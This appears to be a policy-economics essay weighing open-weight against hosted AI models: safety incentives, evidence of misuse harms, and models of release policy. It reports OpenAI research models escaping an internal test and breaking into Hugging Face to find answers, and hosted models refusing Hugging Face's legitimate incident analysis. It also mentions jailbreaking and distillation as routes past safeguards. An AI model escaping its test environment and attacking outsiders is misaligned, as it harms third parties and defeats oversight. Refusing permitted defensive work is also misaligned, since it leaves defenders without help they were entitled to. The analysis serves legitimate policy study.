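Here n is the amount of safety data the provider has used to train the model, and kᵢ is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit the agency's needs less well than the agency's own data. The cost of accidents before anyone does extra safety work is b, β measures how fast that cost falls as the data grow, and a covers the costs that safety work can't reduce.

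Each agency has a target for total safety and makes up whatever the provider leaves undone. If the provider does more, the agencies do less, but total safety never falls.

Tsoy finds that competing agencies do more safety work than would maximise the whole industry's profits. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. Suppose there are five agencies whose products are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Tsoy's formulas imply that 57 cents of each extra dollar an agency earns from safety comes out of its rivals' profits, so the industry gains only 43 cents. Each agency ignores its rivals' losses when deciding how much safety work to do. If β is 1, it aims for about 53% more safety than would be best for the agencies' combined profits.

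In this example, the agencies still do slightly less safety work than would be best for companies and customers together, even when the harm that accidents do to customers is left out. In the model, having more rivals also lowers each agency's profits, which reduces the amount of safety work it can justify.

The provider, by contrast, may do too little safety work even to maximise the industry's own profit. Its work makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it is paid only through access fees, and it can bargain for only part of what the work is worth. Suppose it wins half, ρ is 0.5, the agencies pay by subscription and they also do some safety work of their own. The formulas then imply that the provider does a quarter of the work that would maximise industry profit. The agencies would gain as a group by paying for more, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has chosen how much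 to do, so nobody collects the money from them to fund the extra work.

Tsoy's results cover errors that become rarer as companies add training data, and explicitly exclude catastrophic risks. They also assume that the travel agencies are alike and that AI doesn't let one drive the others out of business. These assumptions may fit real travel agencies reasonably well, but they don't fit some industries that AI is changing quickly.

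The developer of an open-weight model charges no access fee, so it loses the direct financial reward for making its customers safer. It may still earn something indirectly if a safer model attracts more users to its other products. Tsoy discusses this case briefly and finds that total safety work is generally lower when the agencies rely on an open-weight model. In the formulas, the total is lower when a hosted provider would have done more than the agencies' own target. Otherwise the agencies reach the same level by themselves, but five agencies each have to do work that one provider could have done for all of them.

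Misuse changes the result more than the missing fee does. A travel agency loses nothing when a fraudster runs a private copy of the same model, so b is zero in Tsoy's formula for that harm. Neither the agencies nor the provider then does any extra safety work, with or without a fee. Access fees can fund the kinds of safety that customers want, but a hosted provider that spends money to stop fraud against strangers must have other reasons.

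### What hosted providers have at stake

Hosted models harm outsiders too. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. According to Commey's account, OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to an internal research model, which it had been testing for hacking ability with reduced safeguards. This was an accident, not misuse, but it harmed an outsider through a model that OpenAI had not released in any form.

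A hosted provider probably bears more of the harm from misuse than an open developer does. Its records make misuse easier to trace, and the police or a journalist can ask why it didn't act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model and uses it to hurt people.

A hosted provider's safeguards work better than an open developer's because customers can't remove them. Suppose, for illustration, that a hosted provider bears 15% of the harm from misuse, an open developer bears 5%, and a safeguard costs either of them $1.2 million. The hosted provider's safeguard prevents $10 million of harm and saves the company $1.5 million, which is more than it costs. The open developer's safeguard prevents only $5 million of harm, because some users remove it, and saves the company $0.25 million. Only the hosted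 provider will build the safeguard, even if both companies are equally selfish or equally kind.

In one respect, though, the hosted provider has a worse incentive. If a fraudster is a paying customer, the provider loses revenue by closing the account, while the open developer earns no fee from the fraudster.

Hosted providers can also be too cautious. After the break-in, Hugging Face tried to use commercial hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused, apparently because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the company completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. The providers bore little of the burden of those refusals.

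Commey argues more generally that private incentives can push a developer too far towards either hosting a model or releasing it. Hosting gives a company subscription income, data about users and control over what others build, whether or not its restrictions protect anyone. Releasing the weights can spread a company's technology, make it a standard or undercut a competitor's paid product, while other people bear the harm from misuse. A company's preference for hosting or release is therefore poor evidence of which is better for the public.

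### Reputation, conscience and fear of restrictions

Developers of open models care about their reputations. Casper and colleagues argue that effective safeguards would help avoid a backlash against open models, and a developer could lose more from a scandal than the victims did. But concern for reputation protects people only if the public finds out which model was involved. Releasing a model openly can also improve a developer's reputation, since, as Seger and colleagues observe, people think well of companies that call themselves open.

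The survey of technical reports only weakly supports the idea that reputation is enough. Only OpenAI, which has a famous name and a large hosted business to protect, reported testing its model after hostile modification. Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia also have reputations to protect, but their reports didn't mention such tests.

Employees' values also matter, and the formula can account for them. If a company's staff insist on giving up a dollar of profit whenever it would spare strangers at least eight dollars of harm, the company behaves as if χ were 12.5%, which is just enough for it to adopt the safeguard in the first example. But people's values differ, and Seger and colleagues note that many AI researchers deeply value open release itself, both professionally and personally.

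The Chinese developer Z.AI shows that an open developer can take more interest in safety without being paid to. Its 2025 report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of protection that Casper and colleagues looked for. In November 2026 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In it, Tse and colleagues recommend that open developers treat warning signs in tests more conservatively than hosted providers do, because they can't step in after release. Z.AI may not have acted from conscience alone, since a Chinese standards body had also called for clearer security obligations. A framework also costs far less than the safeguards it recommends, so what Z.AI does with its next models will be better evidence of its interest in safety.

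Perhaps the best reason to expect voluntary effort is that one disaster could bring restrictions on all open developers. Suppose there are ten of them, and each would lose $20 million if the government restricted open release. One developer can spend $1.2 million on a safeguard that lowers the chance of restrictions by two percentage points. That is worth $0.4 million to each developer and $4 million to all ten, so as a group they should want it. But the developer that builds it pays $1.2 million for a benefit of $0.4 million. This is free riding again, among developers instead of users. A developer with more than $60 million at stake would pay for the safeguard by itself, as the large cloud company did in the software example.

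Free-riding may also be harder to solve here than it was for software. If wrongdoers can choose the least protected model, extra care by nine developers achieves little when the tenth is careless. This is Varian's weakest-link case, and the careless developer could be a small company with no other products, or one in a country where the restrictions wouldn't apply. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that commercial and geopolitical competition discourages any single developer from holding back.

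Fear of restrictions probably does most to prevent spectacular harm. A biological attack traced to an open-weight model might change the law within weeks, but ten thousand invoice frauds probably would not if each was too small to make the news and none was traced to a particular model.

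## How much harm to others has been traced to open models?

Investigators can rarely tell which model a wrongdoer used, and even when they can, the harm might have happened without it. The evidence linking open models to harm is strongest for sexual images of real people and of children, because offenders share the altered models and discuss them in forums. The evidence is much weaker for hacking and fraud. For biological weapons, it comes from tests and experiments, not from attacks.

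### How researchers measure marginal risk

Much of the debate uses a method from February 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for measuring marginal risk, shown here with the example of invoice fraud:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what skills and money. A lone fraudster is a different threat from an organised gang.
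2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models. Fraudsters sent fake invoices long before AI could write them.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as email filters.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If a filter catches fake invoices equally well whoever wrote them, a better writing tool may add little.
5. Ask how easily the defences could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

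Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the harm, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models on their own systems. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but that took skill. Once somebody had adapted an open image model to a particular person, non-experts could use it.

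The first of these judgements assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not much change the balance between attackers and defenders. In 2026, AI models are finding flaws faster than the volunteers behind projects like OpenSSL can fix them, so the low rating from 2024 is now less reliable and needs fresh evidence.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the method does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* adds that a shared baseline for comparison is often hard to establish.

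### Why a privately run model leaves few traces

The fourth step requires evidence, which is hard to get when people run a model privately. According to Kapoor and colleagues, someone with the weights can run them on their own computer, on rented general-purpose machines or through a company that specialises in hosting models. A specialist host at least knows which model its customers are using, but if a fraudster runs the model on a home computer, nobody else has a record of its use.

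The output seldom identifies the model that produced it. An email does not include the name of the model that wrote it. Image files sometimes contain details of the software that produced them, but users can delete those details.

By contrast, hosted providers can find misuse in their own records. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its hosted model Claude against about 30 organisations. No developer could have written such a report about a model running on the hackers' own machines. Lists of known incidents therefore overrepresent hosted models, and a shortage of cases involving open ones is only weak evidence that they do little harm. Untraced crimes are not evidence against open models either, since the criminal may have used a hosted model or no AI at all.

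### Sexual images of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), published by the Oxford Internet Institute, is a detailed count of open image model variants that people had trained further to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. Most of these variants are small add-on files for a model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and people can make and use them on a home computer.

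The researchers first collected data on every variant that its maker had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing such files. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Some depicted people who were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

Tags can mislead, so the researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of these people were women. The researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

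These figures count tools and downloads, not images or victims. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and could not see what the downloaders did. One person may never use a downloaded file, while another makes thousands of images with it. The count also leaves out files shared privately.

Not every variant produces sexual images. Makers tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". But Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so makers had a reason to avoid the more explicit tags.

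The timing of the uploads gives some evidence of marginal risk. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its Flux model, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the Flux add-ons examined on Civitai were made to depict identifiable people. Older open models could already do this, so Flux seems to have made an existing form of misuse easier or more convincing. Other causes, such as the site's growing popularity, may explain some of the increase.

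All the "Celebrity" variants came from only 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. This suggests a website could reduce the supply by banning a few prolific users. In May 2025, Civitai went further and banned all models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Users responded by saving copies. Two months later, more than 5,000 of the banned models were available on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is far fewer than the 34,000 the Oxford researchers had counted on Civitai, so the ban may have made such models harder to find.

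Hosted models can cause the same harm if the provider allows it. In January 2026, xAI restricted its hosted model Grok after users of the social network X used it to make sexualised images of many women, and of some children. Because xAI hosted the model, it could at least change Grok for all users at once.

### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to have them removed. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse, 14% more than the year before, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

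Although the total rose only modestly, the material shifted heavily to video. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It places 65% of the 2025 videos in the most extreme category under UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. If the total grew by 14%, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,500.

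Still images have since become more common again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. Analysts were finding them almost three times as fast as in 2025, though the increase looks especially steep because 2025 was a low year for still images.

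AI-generated material is still a small share of what the IWF handles. In 2025 it received 491 reports containing such material, up from 193 (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026), and handled 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026). With so few reports involving AI, one large collection could change the annual totals considerably.

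Many of the images harm real children, even when the abuse they show never took place. In December 2025, analysts found 202 specialised models on a single dark-web forum, some of which reproduced the faces of known abuse victims. One such victim, whom the IWF calls Olivia, is now in her twenties. Offenders have used pictures of her childhood abuse to train models that generate new ones.

In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

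The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. Its analysts have seen offenders advise each other against hosted models, and some forums ban members who use them, because the provider might identify the user. This is unusually direct evidence that open weights matter, since offenders themselves say they choose them because nobody monitors their use. But the IWF does not say what proportion of the images came from open models, and it cannot see what people make on their own computers and exchange through encrypted services.

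A developer that releases a well-protected image model today can do little about this abuse, because offenders can keep using older models. A durable safeguard in a new video model could prevent more harm, because realistic AI video is newer and offenders who want it have fewer good substitutes.

### Cyberattacks and fraud

In a few cases, investigators have been able to tell from an attacker's software which open-weight model it used. In July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, described LameHug, a malicious program emailed to Ukrainian officials. The program used a language model to write commands, which it then ran on the victim's computer. CERT-UA identified the model as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence.

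The LameHug malware sent its requests through Hugging Face to a copy of Qwen on an outside server, so a host could have cut the attackers off, as with a closed model. The commands Qwen returned were fairly routine, such as gathering information about the computer and copying documents. A competent hacker could have written them in advance, so the model probably added little to the harm.

A month later, the security company ESET found PromptLock, a program that used OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was their experiment. It harmed nobody, but it showed that a small open-weight model could be used to write ransomware within weeks of the model's release, on a machine no provider monitored.

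For fraud, investigators have mostly identified the models behind tools that criminals sell to each other. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two newer tools sold under the name WormGPT. One used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other used xAI's Grok through its hosted service, so sellers evidently found both kinds of model usable. Identifying a tool's model does not show who lost money to it, or whether its buyers could have written equally good scam emails without it.

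The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to identify the model used in an attack, even with good records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not establish whether the attacker used an open-weight model or bypassed the safeguards of a hosted one.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's final report named GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which was mainly responsible. OpenAI had never intended to release the research model.

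Open weights therefore played no part in the attack, only in Hugging Face's analysis of it afterwards. OpenAI could establish who was responsible because it had records of its own test. If an outsider had run an open-weight model privately, Hugging Face might still not know which model had attacked it.

### Biological weapons

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared versions of it trained for biology and hacking with both open and hosted models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that the model might add slightly, but not substantially, to the biological capabilities of open models.

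*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which were already available to download, did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for a human expert.

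Compared with R1 and Kimi K2, gpt-oss seems to have added little on this test. Its similar score to o3 is less reassuring, because OpenAI can monitor people who use o3 and refuse their requests. An open model of nearly equal ability could make a large difference to someone OpenAI would have refused.

Tests of this kind measure what a model knows, but someone who wants to make a weapon also has to succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, run between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the process of making a virus.

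In the AI group, 5.2% of people (about four) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant either. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

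The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if AI raised the completion rate from about 7% to about 22%. If AI had only doubled the number of novices who succeeded, the trial would probably have missed it.

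The result also provides little evidence about people with training. An experienced biologist who is stuck on one step might get more help from a model than a beginner who struggles with all of them. The trial compared AI with the internet, so it did not test whether open-weight models add anything beyond what hosted models offer.

The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because it ended more than a year ago and models have improved greatly since. Open-weight models have usually been six months to a year behind the best hosted ones, so the strongest open models today are probably more capable than anything the participants used. The improvement could help a novice a lot if their main difficulty is working out why an experiment failed, but it may not help much if the difficulty is working carefully with their hands. Finding out which is true would require a new trial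 with current models.

Developers have also become less sure of their own tests. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's statement does not show that the model could provide such help, but the developer of an open-weight model with similar abilities would have to decide whether to release it based on the same uncertain tests.

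### The evidence by type of harm

The table separates the evidence that a harm occurs from the evidence that open weights made it worse.

| Type of harm | Who bears it | How strong is the evidence? | Did open weights make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | The people shown, nearly all of them women | Strong that the tools are widespread; no reliable count of images or victims | Yes, probably a large one, though Grok shows that a hosted model can do similar harm |
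| AI-generated sexual images of children | Children, including past victims whose images offenders reuse | Strong; analysts have examined thousands of items, and many more are probably out of sight | Yes; offenders prefer open models because nobody monitors them, but the share of images is unknown |
| Cyberattacks | The organisations attacked and their customers | Moderate; investigators have identified the model in only a few cases | Probably little in the LameHug attack, and none in the attack on Hugging Face |
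| Fraud | People and firms that lose money | Weak on which models fraudsters use; criminals sell tools built on both open and hosted ones | Unknown |
| Biological weapons | The public | Indirect; a trial with mid-2025 models found no significant help for novices | Little from gpt-oss compared with other open models of its time; unknown for the models of late 2026 |

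## When does open release help others more than it harms them?

Open release also benefits people who neither develop nor use the model, so it can have positive as well as negative externalities. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends mainly on who gains an ability they would not otherwise have had and what they do with it.

### Benefits that reach outsiders

Many of the usual arguments for open weights, such as low cost and freedom to adapt a model, are about benefits to the model's users. A firm can weigh those benefits for itself when it chooses a model. Other benefits go to people who had no part in that choice.

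Safety research is a clear example. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. If researchers use an open-weight model to find a better way of detecting backdoors, the developers of hosted models can also adopt the method to make their customers safer.

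Defenders who use open models can also benefit others. Hugging Face says it used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 to analyse the July 2026 break-in in hours instead of the usual days, and that the credentials in the attack records never left its own systems. A company that learns sooner what an attacker has taken can protect its customers sooner.

But defenders don't always need public weights for this. Commey suggests that hosted providers could offer an emergency mode to identified incident responders, or that important organisations could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own servers. Anthropic already lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. These arrangements take time to set up, though, and a small company under attack may not have made any. Hugging Face was able to use GLM 5.2 because anyone can download it.

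Privacy and competition mostly benefit users, but some of the gains reach other people. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers does not have to send patients' records to another company, which benefits patients who had no say in the hospital's decision to use a model. Cheap open models may also push down the price of hosted ones. AISI estimates that, on hacking tasks both models solved every time, Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI did not study whether hosted providers have cut their prices in response to open models.

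Less concentrated power is the hardest benefit to value. If a few companies control all the best models, they can refuse customers, watch what people do or withdraw a product that others rely on, and a government can pressure them. Commey counts these dangers as downsides of keeping a model hosted, but has no data on their size. Open weights reduce them less when few people can run the model. Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026.

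### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter. By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. At the time, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that open weights can make AI safer, because defenders need models as capable as the advanced AI that attackers will use, and because a broad community can find and fix weaknesses that a single company would miss. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release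 and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want the government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

They don't discuss who should pay for safeguards or compensate the victims of misuse. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but harm from a privately run model is difficult to demonstrate, and for something like a pandemic the demonstration would come too late. They also don't explain how defenders would stay ahead of attackers who can download the same file on the same day.

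Anthropic replied within days that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control. It added that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

Anthropic disagreed with the letter. It doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. It gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions before release.

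Anthropic did not specify which test results should stop a developer from publishing weights, or what should happen to defenders when hosted models refuse to help with their legitimate work. It acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hoped that self-interest would lead China to cooperate, at least on biological weapons.

Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that becomes more valuable when good models are free. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and free models undercut that business, but it argued against a ban that would have protected it from some of that competition.

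I expect testing to answer only part of the question that divides them, because a test can measure how well a model finds flaws in software but not how quickly a hospital will fix those flaws.

### What decides the balance between attackers and defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The greatest danger often comes from people with intermediate skill, because experts may not need the publication and beginners may not understand it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether a good defence exists and whether it will reach everyone who needs it.

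Shevlane and Dafoe, and later Seger and colleagues, warned against assuming that openness would favour defenders in AI as it often does in software. Defending against a new virus might require producing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people. In the case of fraud, no patch can stop a bookkeeper from trusting a convincing invoice.

### Does wider scrutiny make open models safer?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a more optimistic account. They argue that AI is making work cheap while checking that work remains expensive, because it takes experienced people and there are not many of them. Open weights let more of those people take part in the checking. Catalini and colleagues write the total capacity for oversight as

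S(total) = S(firm) + Ω × S(public)

where S(firm) is the developer's own capacity, S(public) is everyone else's, and Ω is a measure of openness between 0 and 1. If a developer has 50 safety experts and there are 1,000 outside, raising Ω from 0 to 0.1 triples the total from 50 to 150.

On this account, openness improves safety in two ways. Outside researchers can test a developer's claims instead of trusting them. People also use open models in many more industries, countries and languages than a single company could cover, which reveals failures and fixes that would otherwise stay hidden.

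The second of these seems weaker for misuse than for ordinary faults. Unlike a bank that finds an error in its chatbot, a fraudster who finds a useful trick has no reason to report it. Finding a weakness also doesn't fix the copies that wrongdoers already have.

Catalini and colleagues accept that openness may make the worst outcomes worse, but they expect average harm to fall. Their main reason is that determined adversaries already have access to the most capable models. These adversaries can train another model on a hosted model's answers (distillation), or trick the hosted model into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking). Catalini and colleagues cite the work of one well-known jailbreaker as evidence that this is easy.

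Other evidence also supports this premise. The hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state managed to use Claude, and one version of WormGPT ran on Grok. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already caught up enough to make restrictions on hacking ability pointless.

But access to a hosted model is not as good as having the weights. Anthropic could detect the hackers, and fear of being identified keeps some offenders away from hosted models. Ordinary customers have also had no access to some models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations.

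Open models had still not fully caught up by the summer. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. An attacker limited to open models would therefore have been at a real disadvantage, at least for a while.

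The premise is probably true of a well-funded spy agency for most purposes, but much less true of someone who would misuse a model only if it were free, easy to run and private. Catalini and colleagues add that most people who deploy open models act in good faith. That is surely right, but the harm from one user can still exceed the benefits from all the others. If 999 users each bring outsiders $1,000 of benefit and one user causes $5 million of harm, outsiders lose about $4 million overall.

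### Who would have had the model anyway?

Commey's model treats three groups separately. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised gangs, can look for a substitute if a developer withholds its model. They might steal the weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic adversaries act only when it is cheap and easy. The third group is the many separate organisations and volunteers who defend their own systems, and who may lack the money or legal routes to obtain a substitute.

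In the model, a developer can choose among four policies:

1. Keep the model hosted or otherwise controlled.
2. Give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later, which is a form of staged release.
3. Publish the weights at once with safeguards.
4. Publish them at once with minimal restrictions.

Commey assumes that if the developer keeps control, each group finds a substitute at random, at a constant rate of λ per year. The average wait is therefore 1/λ years, and the probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

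If q is how much useful capability the model would give a group, the group's expected capability without release is q × (1 − e^(−λt)), since that is q times the probability of having found a substitute. With immediate release it is simply q. The gain from release is the difference:

q − q × (1 − e^(−λt)) = q × e^(−λt)

The table applies this to Commey's baseline rates, which are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data. The last row assumes that opportunists would never find a substitute.

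| Group | λ | Average wait for a substitute | Gain at 6 months | Gain at 1 year | Gain at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | About 13 months | 0.62q | 0.39q | 0.15q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | About 17 months | 0.70q | 0.50q | 0.25q |
| Opportunistic adversaries | 0 | No substitute | q | q | q |

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries here because defenders would have waited longer without it. Opportunists gain the most. If Catalini and colleagues are right about determined adversaries, the value in the first row falls to almost zero, but the value in the last row stays the same.

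The model may also be more useful to one group than to another. Commey's baseline sets this usefulness, q, at 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With these values, release adds about 0.43 to adversaries' capability after one year and 0.47 to defenders', a smaller difference than if the model were equally useful to both. The order reverses if defenders find substitutes quickly (λ = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (λ = 0.2). Release then adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries' capability as to defenders' after a year.

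These are gains in capability, not in harm or benefit, so a small gain for an adversary who can shut down a power grid may matter more than a large one for a thousand careful maintainers.

### When faster adversaries tip the balance

Commey also works out how quickly adversaries would have to find substitutes before open release became better than control, using a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to capability.

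Let D be the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day, with later harm discounted at a rate of ρ per year. If the developer keeps control, these adversaries still do some of this harm once they find a substitute, which happens at a rate of λ per year. Control therefore prevents only a share ρ / (λ + ρ) of D, or about 27% with Commey's baseline values of 0.35 for ρ and 0.95 for λ.

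Let G be everything else that changes with release. It includes the gains to defenders and other users, minus opportunistic misuse and any lasting losses that follow because nobody can recall the weights. Release is better when G is larger than the harm that control would prevent:

G > D × ρ / (λ + ρ)

If G is a quarter of D, release is the better choice when λ exceeds 1.05, meaning adversaries would wait less than about 11 months on average. If G is a tenth of D, λ has to exceed 3.15, which corresponds to an average wait of under four months.

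Sometimes there is no such threshold. If opportunistic misuse is bad enough to make G negative, control is better however fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If G is larger than D, release is better even if they would never find any. So "the Chinese government will have it soon anyway" is a reasonable point in favour of release, but it isn't enough to decide the question.

Commey then compares all four policies in a fuller version, where a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. With the baseline values, giving defenders the model first does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and both do clearly better than the other two. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs.

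| Policy | Where it tends to do best | Share of combinations where it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries find substitutes slowly | 18.3% |
| Defenders first, then release | Misuse is fairly high, but wide access for defenders is valuable | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | Misuse is moderate | 43.6% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | Misuse is very low, so safeguards mostly get in the way | 6.8% |

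The model assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards from open weights. In the baseline, safeguards are still worth having because they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the AI only 13% less useful for defence.

The shares in the table depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of values and in 32.3% with a wider range. Each policy can be best under some plausible-looking assumptions, so someone who favours one policy for every model needs evidence about the inputs.

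That evidence is mostly missing. Commey lists six things that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries need to obtain an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long defenders need, and what it costs them to do so legally;
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection;
- how many attackers would act only if a model were easily available, and how much harm they would do;
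- how much extra protection wider participation produces, and whether attack or defence gets more out of the same capability;
- how often hosted providers block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

### How long do defenders have?

There is partial evidence on the timing, at least for hacking. Giving a model to defenders first creates a real head start only if they put their protection in place before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, Commey shows that the probability of this is

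μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is again the adversaries' rate. In the baseline μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. A three-month window succeeds 42% of the time and a one-year window 70%. A longer window can't raise the figure much further, because some adversaries will find a substitute first. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, even a one-year window succeeds just 11% of the time.

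AISI's July 2026 tests give some idea of how long the window might be. AISI compared open models with hosted ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One simulation had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On the long simulation, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It described the gap as time in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can prepare.

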